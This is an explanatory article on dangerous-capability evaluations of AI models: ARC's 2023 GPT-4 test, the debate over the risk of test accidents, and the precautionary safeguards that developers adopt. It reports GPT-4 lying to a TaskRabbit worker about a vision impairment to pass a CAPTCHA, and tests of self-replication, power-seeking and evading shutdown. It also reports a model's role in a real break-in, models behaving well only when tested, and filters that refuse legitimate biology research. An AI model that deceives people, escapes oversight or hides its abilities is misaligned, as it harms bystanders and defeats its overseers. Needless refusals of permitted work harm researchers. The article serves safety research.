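# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities: the risk of missing a capability against the risk of an accident

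## What dangerous-capability tests are, and the 2023 dispute over their safety

A **dangerous-capability test** checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it is inclined to. Evaluators look for abilities such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or operating independently against the wishes of the people responsible for the model. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, usually before a release, and so do some outside organisations.

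Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to show an ability that the model has (a **missed capability**), and the developer then releases the model because of false reassurance. Or the test itself may cause harm outside the test environment (a **test accident**). In early 2023, people mainly argued about test accidents on a web forum. By September 2026, several tests had ended in real break-ins, and the president of METR, an independent organisation that tests models, was submitting written testimony about one of them to the US Senate.

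### What the tests are for

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable upheaval in the political order. They listed nine abilities worth testing for. Some are offensive, such as hacking, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Others would help a model escape human control, such as telling a test from real use and "self-proliferation", which means getting out of the local environment, earning money and paying for computers to run more AI systems.

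The same paper distinguished what a model can do from what it is disposed to do, and proposed a rule of thumb. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. The assumption is pessimistic because good behaviour in testing proves little, as Barnes pointed out in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published by the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that the public will try, and a sufficiently able model might behave well only while it is being tested. What a model is disposed to do matters much less if it lacks the ability to do it.

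Three groups do the testing. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive its replies. Auditors judge independently whether the model is safe to release, or whether it is safe to train its successor. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to begin, delay or pause a training run, whether to release the model and with what restrictions, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard the model against theft. Barnes put particular weight on the decision to train. She thought a laboratory should have to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model, because use inside the company or by a few early customers could be almost as risky as use by everyone.

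Basing a decision on a test result requires a **capability threshold**, a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add protections or hold a model back. In 2023, Barnes and her team used the threshold of whether a model could plausibly replicate itself autonomously, which would involve copying itself to another server and making the money to pay for that server. They wanted to consider the worst case, so they assumed no human resistance and deliberately left out whether anyone would notice the copies and shut them down.

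Most of the work then goes into **elicitation**, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, more attempts, more computing time or extra training. In the cycle Barnes described, the team works out the easiest route to a takeover, isolates the hardest steps and turns them into tasks. It then watches how the model fails at a task, and if a slightly different tool might have got the model past the obstacle, the team supplies that tool and tries again. The result is meant to be an upper bound on the model's ability, with some margin for cleverer tricks that other people will find after the release.

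The **safeguards** that companies add to the models they release can hinder elicitation. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous material), and monitor use. A refusal can look the same as an inability, so developers often switch safeguards off for a capability test. The evaluator may therefore be working with a more dangerous model than any customer will. The usual precaution is a **sandbox**, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems, but in the case that began the public argument, the main precaution was a person.

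### ARC's test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. Beth Barnes led its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. ARC also examined Anthropic's model, Claude, in the same exercise. *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, ARC's post on the work, defined the danger as the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), which announced the fuller account, is dated 17 March.

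The researchers began with a prompt in which they told the model that it was running on a cloud server and explained the commands it could use to run code, delegate tasks to fresh copies of itself, use a browser and reason in writing before acting. They also gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They first asked it for plans to achieve the whole goal or parts of it, such as acquiring money, and judged whether the plans could plausibly succeed. They then tested the model on the individual tasks the plans required, such as using the money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a new cloud server.

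In this second stage, a researcher went through the task with the model one step at a time. The model proposed a command, and the researcher ran it on a real cloud server and put the output into the next prompt. This was slow, but ARC did not have to guess whether a command would work, and a person saw each action before it took effect. When the model failed, the researchers tried to measure how close it had come to success, for instance by correcting a mistake and seeing whether the model then finished the task or failed in a new way.

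ARC's researchers sometimes gave the model a lot of help. They had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person acted as the browser, clicking where the model's output directed and describing what appeared. Barnes thought this did little to distort the result because other people were already building such tools, which existed by the time of her interview. Her team also sometimes had the model generate several options and let a human choose the most promising, or edited out particular errors such as invented facts. These were substitutes for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so its researchers looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove and removed them by hand.

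ARC used prearranged targets for the harmful tasks. In the test of phishing, or stealing passwords with deceptive messages, the targets were either people who had agreed to take part, such as a friend who supplied an email address, or ARC employees playing a role. The researchers sometimes faked a success, for example by telling the model that it had obtained somebody's identity, to see whether its next steps were sensible. The steps often were not sensible. Barnes recalled that the model could identify all the parts of a phishing campaign but would reach the step of sending the email before it had built the website that the email linked to.

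To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, the model turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker had not agreed to take part in a test. According to Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the worker asked, with a laughing symbol, whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode became famous as a case of machine deception, which rather obscured how the test was run. Without the worker's knowledge, an ARC researcher was copying the model's messages into the chat by hand, and would have taken over if the worker had been heading for a bad experience.

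*More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* reported that neither GPT-4 nor Claude could autonomously make and carry out the dangerous plans, though both succeeded at several of the necessary components. ARC added that its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons". One obvious gap was the lack of fine-tuning. Another was that ARC had tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts, and both improvements were relevant to the earlier model's failures.

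### The argument on LessWrong

ARC's test drew criticism on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for many years. Several users compared the test to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make an organism more dangerous in order to study it.

A commenter writing as a member of ARC accepted the comparison, or at least referred to "gain-of-function-like research" that ARC had to handle carefully. The commenter judged the evaluation much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release of GPT-4, and less likely still when compared with the training of GPT-5. The commenter saw a "much larger risk" in underestimating what models could do and walking into danger than in causing an accident during an evaluation. Careful management could make the ratio between the two risks "very extreme", but that would require "actually doing the work".

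The commenter's claim was only about one test, given its details, on one model that OpenAI was about to release widely. The extreme ratio was a conjecture about what careful work could achieve, and the commenter did not estimate either risk. The commenter also expected the problem to grow, so that how it was handled would matter more as models became more intelligent, and still more if ARC adopted riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

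Many of the objections came from a user called Dyingwithdignity1, who thought ARC's way of probing GPT-4 for dangers was reckless but did not dispute that somebody should do it. The most concrete complaint was about containment. Virologists examine new pathogens in laboratories of the highest biosafety level, and researchers examine malicious software on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to any network, but ARC had used cloud servers and members of the public. Dyingwithdignity1 asked whether anyone would test a new strain of Ebola by spraying it around an airport's baggage check. A separate objection was that the test was "probably unethical" because it used people who did not know what they were dealing with.

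The objector did not think GPT-4 could do much harm, but thought GPT-6 might, and that running the same test on a model that really was dangerous "would be game over". In this view, ARC was setting a bad precedent, and the harmless outcome made the precedent worse because it would encourage people to repeat the test.

ARC's safety case relied on researchers to step in if the model was about to do something unsafe. But a common worry about very capable AI is that people will be unable to follow its plans, and Dyingwithdignity1 thought overseers would very likely fail to recognise dangerous instructions. Another reader gave the example of a model that writes an elaborate program in Rust for a researcher who knows only Python. The researcher runs it because it looks innocent.

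ARC's defenders argued mainly that other people's access to the model posed a greater risk. One of them said that thousands of people had been using the model before ARC did, including OpenAI's employees and customers such as Microsoft. Some of those employees had access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, while ARC did not. The commenter argued that a model capable of manipulating ARC's staff would already have found people who were easier to manipulate. OpenAI was also going to release the model within weeks, and the public would then connect it to the internet without a researcher reading each command. In relative terms, the commenter said, giving GPT-4 to ARC was like moving a virus from a wet market to a high-security laboratory.

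Dyingwithdignity1 had also written as if ARC had allowed the model to try to replicate itself on another server. The defender replied that ARC had not, but Dyingwithdignity1 still called the self-replication experiment "borderline suicidal" later in the exchange. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. ARC did test whether the model could carry out the steps needed for replication, and one task was to set up an open-source language model on a new server. But GPT-4's weights were not available to copy, so the model could not have replicated itself.

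The defender said the alternative was no test at all. This person put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 80 per cent, but the chance that a failed ARC test would cause one at far below 1 per cent. They thought there was a more than 1 per cent chance that ARC's testing would save the world by providing a warning in time. The defender gave no calculation for these figures, and they are best read as a statement of conviction.

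Someone else offered an analogy in which researchers are about to put a virus in the tacos at their taco stand, but first give it to a second group to find out whether it is dangerous. This, the person argued, is surely better than just selling the tacos. Dyingwithdignity1 replied that, judging by the description of the tests, the second group had given the virus to another taco stand and watched to see whether everyone died.

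The defenders had the stronger argument about GPT-4 itself. If thousands of people already use a model with little supervision, a few testers who watch every step add almost no danger. But this argument depends on the model already being widely used, which is not true of every test. An evaluator may receive a model before any customer does, or with its safeguards switched off, or may fine-tune it to be more dangerous than the version on sale. In each of those cases, the test could be the riskiest thing anyone is doing with the model. The objection about precedent concerned future, more capable models. The defender replied that ARC was setting a great precedent, since the alternative at the time was to release models without any test of this sort, and that ARC would improve its security as models became more dangerous. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that the same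 procedure would be safe with a more capable model.

The answer to the objection about overseers was weaker. The claim that other people were even less careful is a fair defence of ARC, but it does not show that a careful person would catch a dangerous plan. Testing GPT-4 could not settle this, because the model was not capable enough to produce such a plan. Step-by-step approval also works only if the model acts slowly enough for someone to read everything it proposes.

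The objector had proposed using an isolated machine, so ARC's choice wasn't simply between its own test and no test. But a model cannot rent a server or hire a worker on a machine with no network. ARC would have had to simulate those steps, as it did with the stolen identities, and would have learned less about whether the model could manage them in the real world. This is the problem with simply preferring the more cautious option. Another participant listed ways that future evaluations might do harm, put falsely certifying a model as safe at the top, and marked it as obvious. The same list included methods for making AI more dangerous that were too strong, because they might leak, and methods that were too weak, because a bad actor could easily go further than the evaluators had.

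### The standard ARC Evals set itself

Barnes addressed the gain-of-function question directly in her interview. She said she would worry less about ARC's experiments if they were not very dangerous compared with what everyone else was doing with the models. Widespread use without disaster suggests that the risk is lower than feared, and widespread use of a model that may be dangerous makes it more urgent to measure the danger and warn people to stop. But she acknowledged that ARC might sometimes be the main party "fine-tuning for nefariousness", and in those cases she wanted to use harmless stand-ins. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a laboratory's training methods can remove deceptive intentions from a model's hidden reasoning when the laboratory sees only the visible part. Instead of creating a deceptive model, the evaluator could train a model to make snide remarks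 in its hidden reasoning and see whether the laboratory's methods remove them.

ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* announced a panel of outside advisers. The organisation conceded that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. It accepted primary responsibility for not imposing unreasonable risk on society, and committed to imposing risks only where they were "small compared to risks imposed by AI developers themselves" and brought "commensurate benefits".

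Without the second condition, a weak test could meet the first too easily. Such a test is unlikely to cause an accident, but it is also unlikely to find anything that would justify even a small risk. The first condition is relative, however, so the more risk developers take, the more an evaluator may take while still seeming cautious by comparison. Barnes's second reason offers some justification for this, since a reckless industry has a greater need for warnings. But a bystander harmed by a test would presumably care how large the risk had been, not how it compared with OpenAI's.

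## Weighing a missed capability against an accident

Checking whether a test meets the standard that ARC Evals set itself requires comparing the harm it might prevent with the harm it might cause on the same scale. The simple model below, developed for this reference, uses expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

### What a test averts and what it adds

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether to run a series of tests for one dangerous capability. Let

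- *q* be the chance that the AI model has the capability;
- *s* be the chance that the tests show it, if the model has it;
- *d* be the chance that the finding changes the developer's decision in time, if the tests show it;
- *H* be the harm to expect if the model has the capability and nobody recognises it;
- *a* be the chance of an accident over the whole series of tests;
- *A* be the harm that an accident would do.

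If nobody tests, the expected harm is *qH*. If somebody does, the harm from the capability still follows unless the tests show it and the developer then acts. That part falls to *q*(1 − *sd*)*H*, while the chance of an accident adds *aA*. Testing therefore averts *q·s·d·H* and adds *a·A*, and it pays when

*q · s · d · H* > *a · A*

The commenter who defended ARC in 2023 weighed the risk of an accident against the risk of underestimating what models can do, which in this notation is *aA* against *qH*. But no test removes all of *qH*, because tests miss things and a company may go ahead whatever they show. A high *qH* is therefore no reason to run a test whose results will be ignored.

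The estimate of accident risk has to cover the whole series of runs, because evaluators rarely run a test only once. If each run independently carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, a thousand runs carry about a 1 per cent chance.

### When only a dangerous model can cause the accident

Often the ability under test is the one that would cause the accident. A model that cannot break into computers will not break out of a sandbox and into somebody's network. Let *a′* be the chance of an accident if the model has the capability, and suppose that a model without it causes none. Then *a* = *q·a′*, and the condition becomes

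*q · s · d · H* > *q · a′ · A*

The *q* on each side cancels, leaving *a′* < *s·d·H*/*A*. If an accident would do as much harm as a missed capability, so that *A* equals *H*, testing is worthwhile only when *a′* is below *s·d*.

This means that someone who thinks the model is almost certainly harmless and someone who thinks it is probably dangerous should agree about whether to run the test. An evaluator can't excuse a careless test by saying the model is probably harmless, because if it is harmless, the test also has nothing to find. The value of *q* still determines the size of the net benefit, which matters if the test takes staff and computers away from other work.

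The cancellation fails if a model can cause an accident without having the capability under test. For example, a model that knows little virology might attack the server that holds the answers during a virology test. Some risk of an accident then remains however small *q* becomes, so a low *q* counts against testing.

As an invented example, let *q* be 0.05, *s* 0.7, *d* 0.5 and *a′* 0.01, and let *H* and *A* both be 1,000 units. Testing averts 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 17.5 units and adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5 units, so it averts 35 times as much as it adds. If the developer has announced a launch date and will almost certainly keep to it, so that *d* is 0.01, testing averts only 0.35 units and still adds 0.5, which makes it harmful on balance. The whole risk from a missed capability, *qH*, is 50 units in both cases, a hundred times the risk of an accident, so someone who compared only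 those two figures would approve the second test as well as the first.

Testing breaks even here when *d* is about 1.4 per cent, which is a low requirement for a developer. The 2023 commenter's conclusion usually holds with numbers close to these, but nobody has measured the real ones. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used a threshold stated in words for their argument about hacking risk because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. They thought that tying test results to such a number would suggest a rigour that the field lacks. For the same reason, the comparison here is much more useful for finding what would have to be true for a test to be worth running than for deciding whether it is.

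### Four premises

The conclusion that testing is better than not testing depends on four premises: the developer would go ahead with the model anyway, the test is sensitive, someone acts on the result, and an accident is unlikely or small. The table shows the example with one premise failing at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm averted | Harm added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a 2 per cent chance that the developer would go ahead without the test | 0.35 | 0.5 |
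| Tests almost never show the capability (*s* = 0.01) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Findings almost never change the decision (*d* = 0.01) | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| A capable model often causes an accident (*a′* = 0.4) | 17.5 | 20 |

ARC's defenders had good reason to accept the premise that release would go ahead, since OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 to everybody. The premise is weaker for a model that has never left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later deactivated the model. The test caused harm, and the release that might have justified the risk never happened. Before the break-in, OpenAI may have intended to release the model, so the case does not show that the premise looked false at the time.

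A developer can also postpone a risky test until it can be run more safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and described pausing work until it could resume in better-isolated environments. If such a pause is possible, the developer may be able to run a safer test next month instead of a risky one today. People who defend a risky test as the only alternative to releasing the model untested need to explain why the developer can't wait.

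Developers themselves acknowledge that their tests may miss capabilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found a more basic fault in Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5. The tests covered only the version with its safeguards on, so refusals could have been mistaken for inability.

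Critics of the companies dispute the premise that someone acts. Anthropic sorts its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company promised in September 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but in May 2025 it released an ASL-3 model without a public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The revision may have been sensible, but outsiders have little reason to assume a high *d* if a company can rewrite a commitment before it becomes inconvenient.

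There is also evidence for the premise that test results change decisions. OpenAI slowed the development of a model called Astra after its tests in August 2026 gave worrying results, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. The tests were recent and the company gave them as its reason, so this is about as clear an example as an outsider could expect to see.

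Dyingwithdignity1 disputed the premise about accidents in 2023, expecting the same test to end in disaster if the model were truly dangerous. The example already allows for half of this objection by making *A* as large as *H*. That may be too pessimistic for most tests, because staff can shut a test down, while millions of people have access to a released model for months. It may also be too optimistic if the evaluators have trained the model to be more dangerous than any version the public will get. Limiting the damage makes a large difference in either case. If *A* falls from 1,000 units to 10, testing is the better choice even when *d* is only 0.01, because it averts 0.35 units and adds 0.005. The 2026 record, described below, gives evidence of how often accidents happen in practice.

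### Tests that are late or insensitive

The comparison treats *s* as a fixed number, but it changes as AI systems improve. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the change. They place danger on a single scale and assign each level *y* a detection rate *r*(*y*), which is high where tests are good at picking up danger and low where they are poor or absent. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. A system at true level *y*ₜ automatically fails every test aimed above that level. The chance that the evaluators have missed its crossing of a threshold *y*\* is then

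exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

Only tests aimed between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold. When a system has just crossed, there is no gap between the two, so the evaluators are certain to miss it. The chance of a miss falls as the system moves further past the threshold, and it falls faster when the detection rate is higher. The *s* in the simple comparison is one minus this chance. With a constant detection rate of 0.5, a system one point past the threshold has an *s* of 0.39, and with a rate of 2, *s* is 0.86.

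In the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and systems gain one point at each time step. Bova and his co-authors compare a sensitive set of tests with one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their figures. If the tests cover the whole scale evenly, the sensitive set detects that systems have crossed the threshold after half a step on average, and the insensitive set after one and a half steps. Even the insensitive set has less than a one in ten chance of missing the crossing by the time systems reach the top of the scale.

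The gap widens if testing is weaker above the threshold. If nobody has had the money or time to build harder tests, and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the sensitive set still misses the crossing only about one time in ten. The insensitive set now misses it about four times in ten, since exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) is 0.41. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than eight times in ten, because good tests for lower levels of danger don't help there.

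Evaluators who build only the harder tests and neglect the levels around the threshold detect the crossing about one step later, and until then they have little idea how fast the danger is rising. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

They also argue that a developer that starts testing late has to invest more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger. With no earlier results to go on, it is also less likely to aim the tests at the right level. In the simple comparison, delay lowers *s*, and it also lowers *d* because a finding that arrives after the release can't change the release. Competition makes the delay worse. In one of their simulations, developers invest well in tests at first and then cut back under commercial pressure. The early tests keep the estimates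 accurate until the systems become too capable for them. A large error then appears just past the threshold, so a good testing record may be most misleading at the point where accuracy matters most.

Even a sensitive test can be wasted if developers dismiss its results or report them misleadingly. One barrier they list is motivated reasoning, in which staff working to a tight deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. Another is reporting the risk only after adding safeguards, which makes the model look safe and lets further training go ahead even if the model is dangerous without them.

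The numbers are illustrative, so the half-step and one-and-a-half-step lags are not forecasts, and the paper explains why detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations. Its model covers only the benefits of testing, since it has no false positives and does not count the harm from a capability or from a test. The case for starting early is probably stronger than the paper makes it, because a system still short of the threshold is less able to cause a serious accident during the test.

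### Assuming the capability

A developer with inconclusive results can assume that the model has the capability and protect against it, instead of running more revealing tests or hoping that the model lacks it.

In the simple comparison, the assumption works like a test that catches every dangerous model, causes no accidents, and flags every harmless model. Let *C* be the loss from needlessly restricting a harmless model, and suppose that the company acts on an assumption as readily as on a finding. With the numbers from the first example, the assumption averts *q·d·H* = 25 units and loses 0.95*C*. Testing came out 17 units ahead, so the assumption is better if *C* is below about 8.4 units, ignoring the loss from restricting the few models that a test would catch. If *q* is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the limit rises to 160 units. The chance that the model is dangerous therefore matters a great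 deal here, although it did not affect the choice between testing and not testing. Precaution is reasonable for a model close to the threshold but wasteful for one far below it.

Anthropic's policy similarly requires the company to apply the higher standard if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not required the higher standard. In May 2025 the company applied that standard to the next model, Claude Opus 4, while acknowledging that it had not determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic was concerned that Opus 4 might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

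The protections were fairly narrow. Classifiers screened conversations for help with extended weapons work, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, because a slow theft of such a large file would be hard to hide. Acting early gave the company practice with the protections before it was sure it needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

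OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs for a user. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of danger. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together bring a model to it.

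The evidence was mixed enough to make that reasonable. The agent did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology questions. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged one and a half. Biologists who spent several hours with a version without safeguards found that it answered knowledge questions nearly as well as an expert. They also found errors that could have cost a semi-experienced person months of work and thousands of dollars.

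Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision to Fortune (2025). NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside assessment of the company's approach to biosecurity, called the classification the kind of precaution that the field needs. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that the security standard attached to High was vague and that nobody outside could check whether OpenAI had met it. This is a weakness of the third option, because a developer gets credit for caution when it announces the classification, but the protection depends on measures that outsiders mostly cannot see.

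OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), which reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for dangerous actions when the model was used as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The protections for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had mainly concerned thieves and customers, while those for Astra also covered the company's own tests.

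OpenAI confirmed that suspicion in less than four weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that evaluation, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it work out a complete attack on a well-protected browser. If OpenAI had waited for these results before tightening security, it would have run some of its most revealing tests under the old rules.

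All three companies made their decisions after testing and finding that they could not rule the danger out. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study of eight AI companies' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI, gives a reason to expect this outcome often. Ho and Berg concluded that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous, because answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. By June 2025, models had come close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks, so the tests could no longer show that a strong model added little risk. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the available evidence did not rule out the danger.

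### The cost of false alarms

A disaster may eventually reveal a missed capability, but no such event reveals a needless restriction, so the restriction continues. If Claude Opus 4 was never capable enough to need the stricter protections, nothing will happen to show it. OpenAI carried the precautionary High classification over from ChatGPT agent to its next main model, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence. A temporary assumption can easily become permanent this way, particularly when the company sees no safe or affordable test that would settle the question.

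Much of the burden falls on people who ask harmless questions. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent's biology answers caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous material in a set of examples chosen for their difficulty, but about 35 per cent of the items it flagged were harmless. Everyday conversations are easier to judge, so ordinary users did not face these same rates. Still, OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous material.

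BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark by Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors, suggests that safeguards can hinder legitimate research without reliably providing protection. It has 61 ordinary research tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the ordinary tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards, usually because a filter acted before the model had begun to reason about the task. In the simple comparison, a safeguard of that kind raises *C* while *d* stays low.

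Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, but it was difficult to tell such a person from a doctor or a student. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise filter that cut the diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's own testing. The company said that waiting for this filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists cannot yet use it for their research.

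One remedy is to verify who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers give answers with both harmless and harmful uses only to verified users, because the same question can be innocent from one person and dangerous from another. The paper is only a high-level proposal, but OpenAI was already building such a programme for biology in July 2025, and gave a small group of testers first access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. A false alarm does less harm to users who can get verified. Verification helps less for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, who may have good reasons for asking but no institution to vouch for them.

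Precaution during development also has drawbacks. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. A significant number of research workloads were still waiting for safer environments, and the company gave priority to its safety research. With less computing power and fewer places to work, evaluators may run fewer tests, which would make them less likely to learn whether the precaution was necessary.

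After repeated false alarms, people may also stop believing those who raise them, even when a warning is true. One participant in the 2023 argument listed this among the dangers of future evaluations. Companies reduce that danger when they say plainly that they are acting on a suspicion, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### Not knowing which protections the model needs

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability also loses information it needs to choose protections. Bowen and colleagues set out four combinations of results from testing a model with and without its safeguards. A model that lacks dangerous capabilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests is probably safe even if anyone can download its weights. If it lacks the capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, though the developer should improve the refusals before its next, stronger model. A capable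 model that refuses reliably may be safe behind a controlled interface, but the developer must keep the weights secret and protect them from theft. If a capable model refuses poorly, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards are better.

A developer that hasn't measured the capability cannot tell a harmless model with poor refusals from a dangerous one, and if it is cautious it will hold both back. It also doesn't know how strong its safeguards need to be. Safeguards that are adequate for a model just above the threshold may be useless for one far beyond it, and both models would get the same High or Critical label.

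Goemans and colleagues distinguish three arguments for a model's safety. The simplest is inability: the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability can't use this argument. It must argue instead that the safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included attacks on its safeguards and simulations in which the model had a chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. These are also tests, and a developer that assumes the capability has to treat the model as dangerous while running them.

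## How tests come to understate what a model can do

A developer arguing that its model can't do harm has to rely on tests the model failed, and failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that breaks into a server can clearly break into that kind of server. When it fails, the evaluators don't know whether it lacked the ability or whether they gave it the wrong tools, stopped it too early or marked a correct answer wrong.

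### What a failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure cannot set an upper bound. Their reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that manages only some steps of an attack may learn the others while it works.

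How much it matters that a test understates a model's abilities depends on who might do the harm. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators only need to draw more out of the model than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. If the worry is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what it can do, because it might use abilities that no human has found a way to elicit.

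In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart listed other assumptions behind concluding that a model is safe because it failed a test. One is that the evaluators have thought of every route to serious harm. Another is that the tasks in the test are necessary steps towards that harm, since otherwise a model could fail them and cause the harm another way. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence was inadequate.

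Bowen and colleagues replied that policymakers can treat test results as lower bounds and keep a conservative safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart had already granted that protections should go beyond what the tests show. Their objection is that a lower bound doesn't show how far beyond. The right safety margin depends on how far tests of that kind usually fall short, and the measured shortfalls described below range from almost nothing to a factor of twenty.

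Even so, a failure can be good evidence. Take *q*, the chance that a model has the capability, and *s*, the chance that the tests then show it, from the simple comparison above, and suppose that the tests never show a capability that the model lacks. The chance that a model has the capability although it failed the tests is then

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

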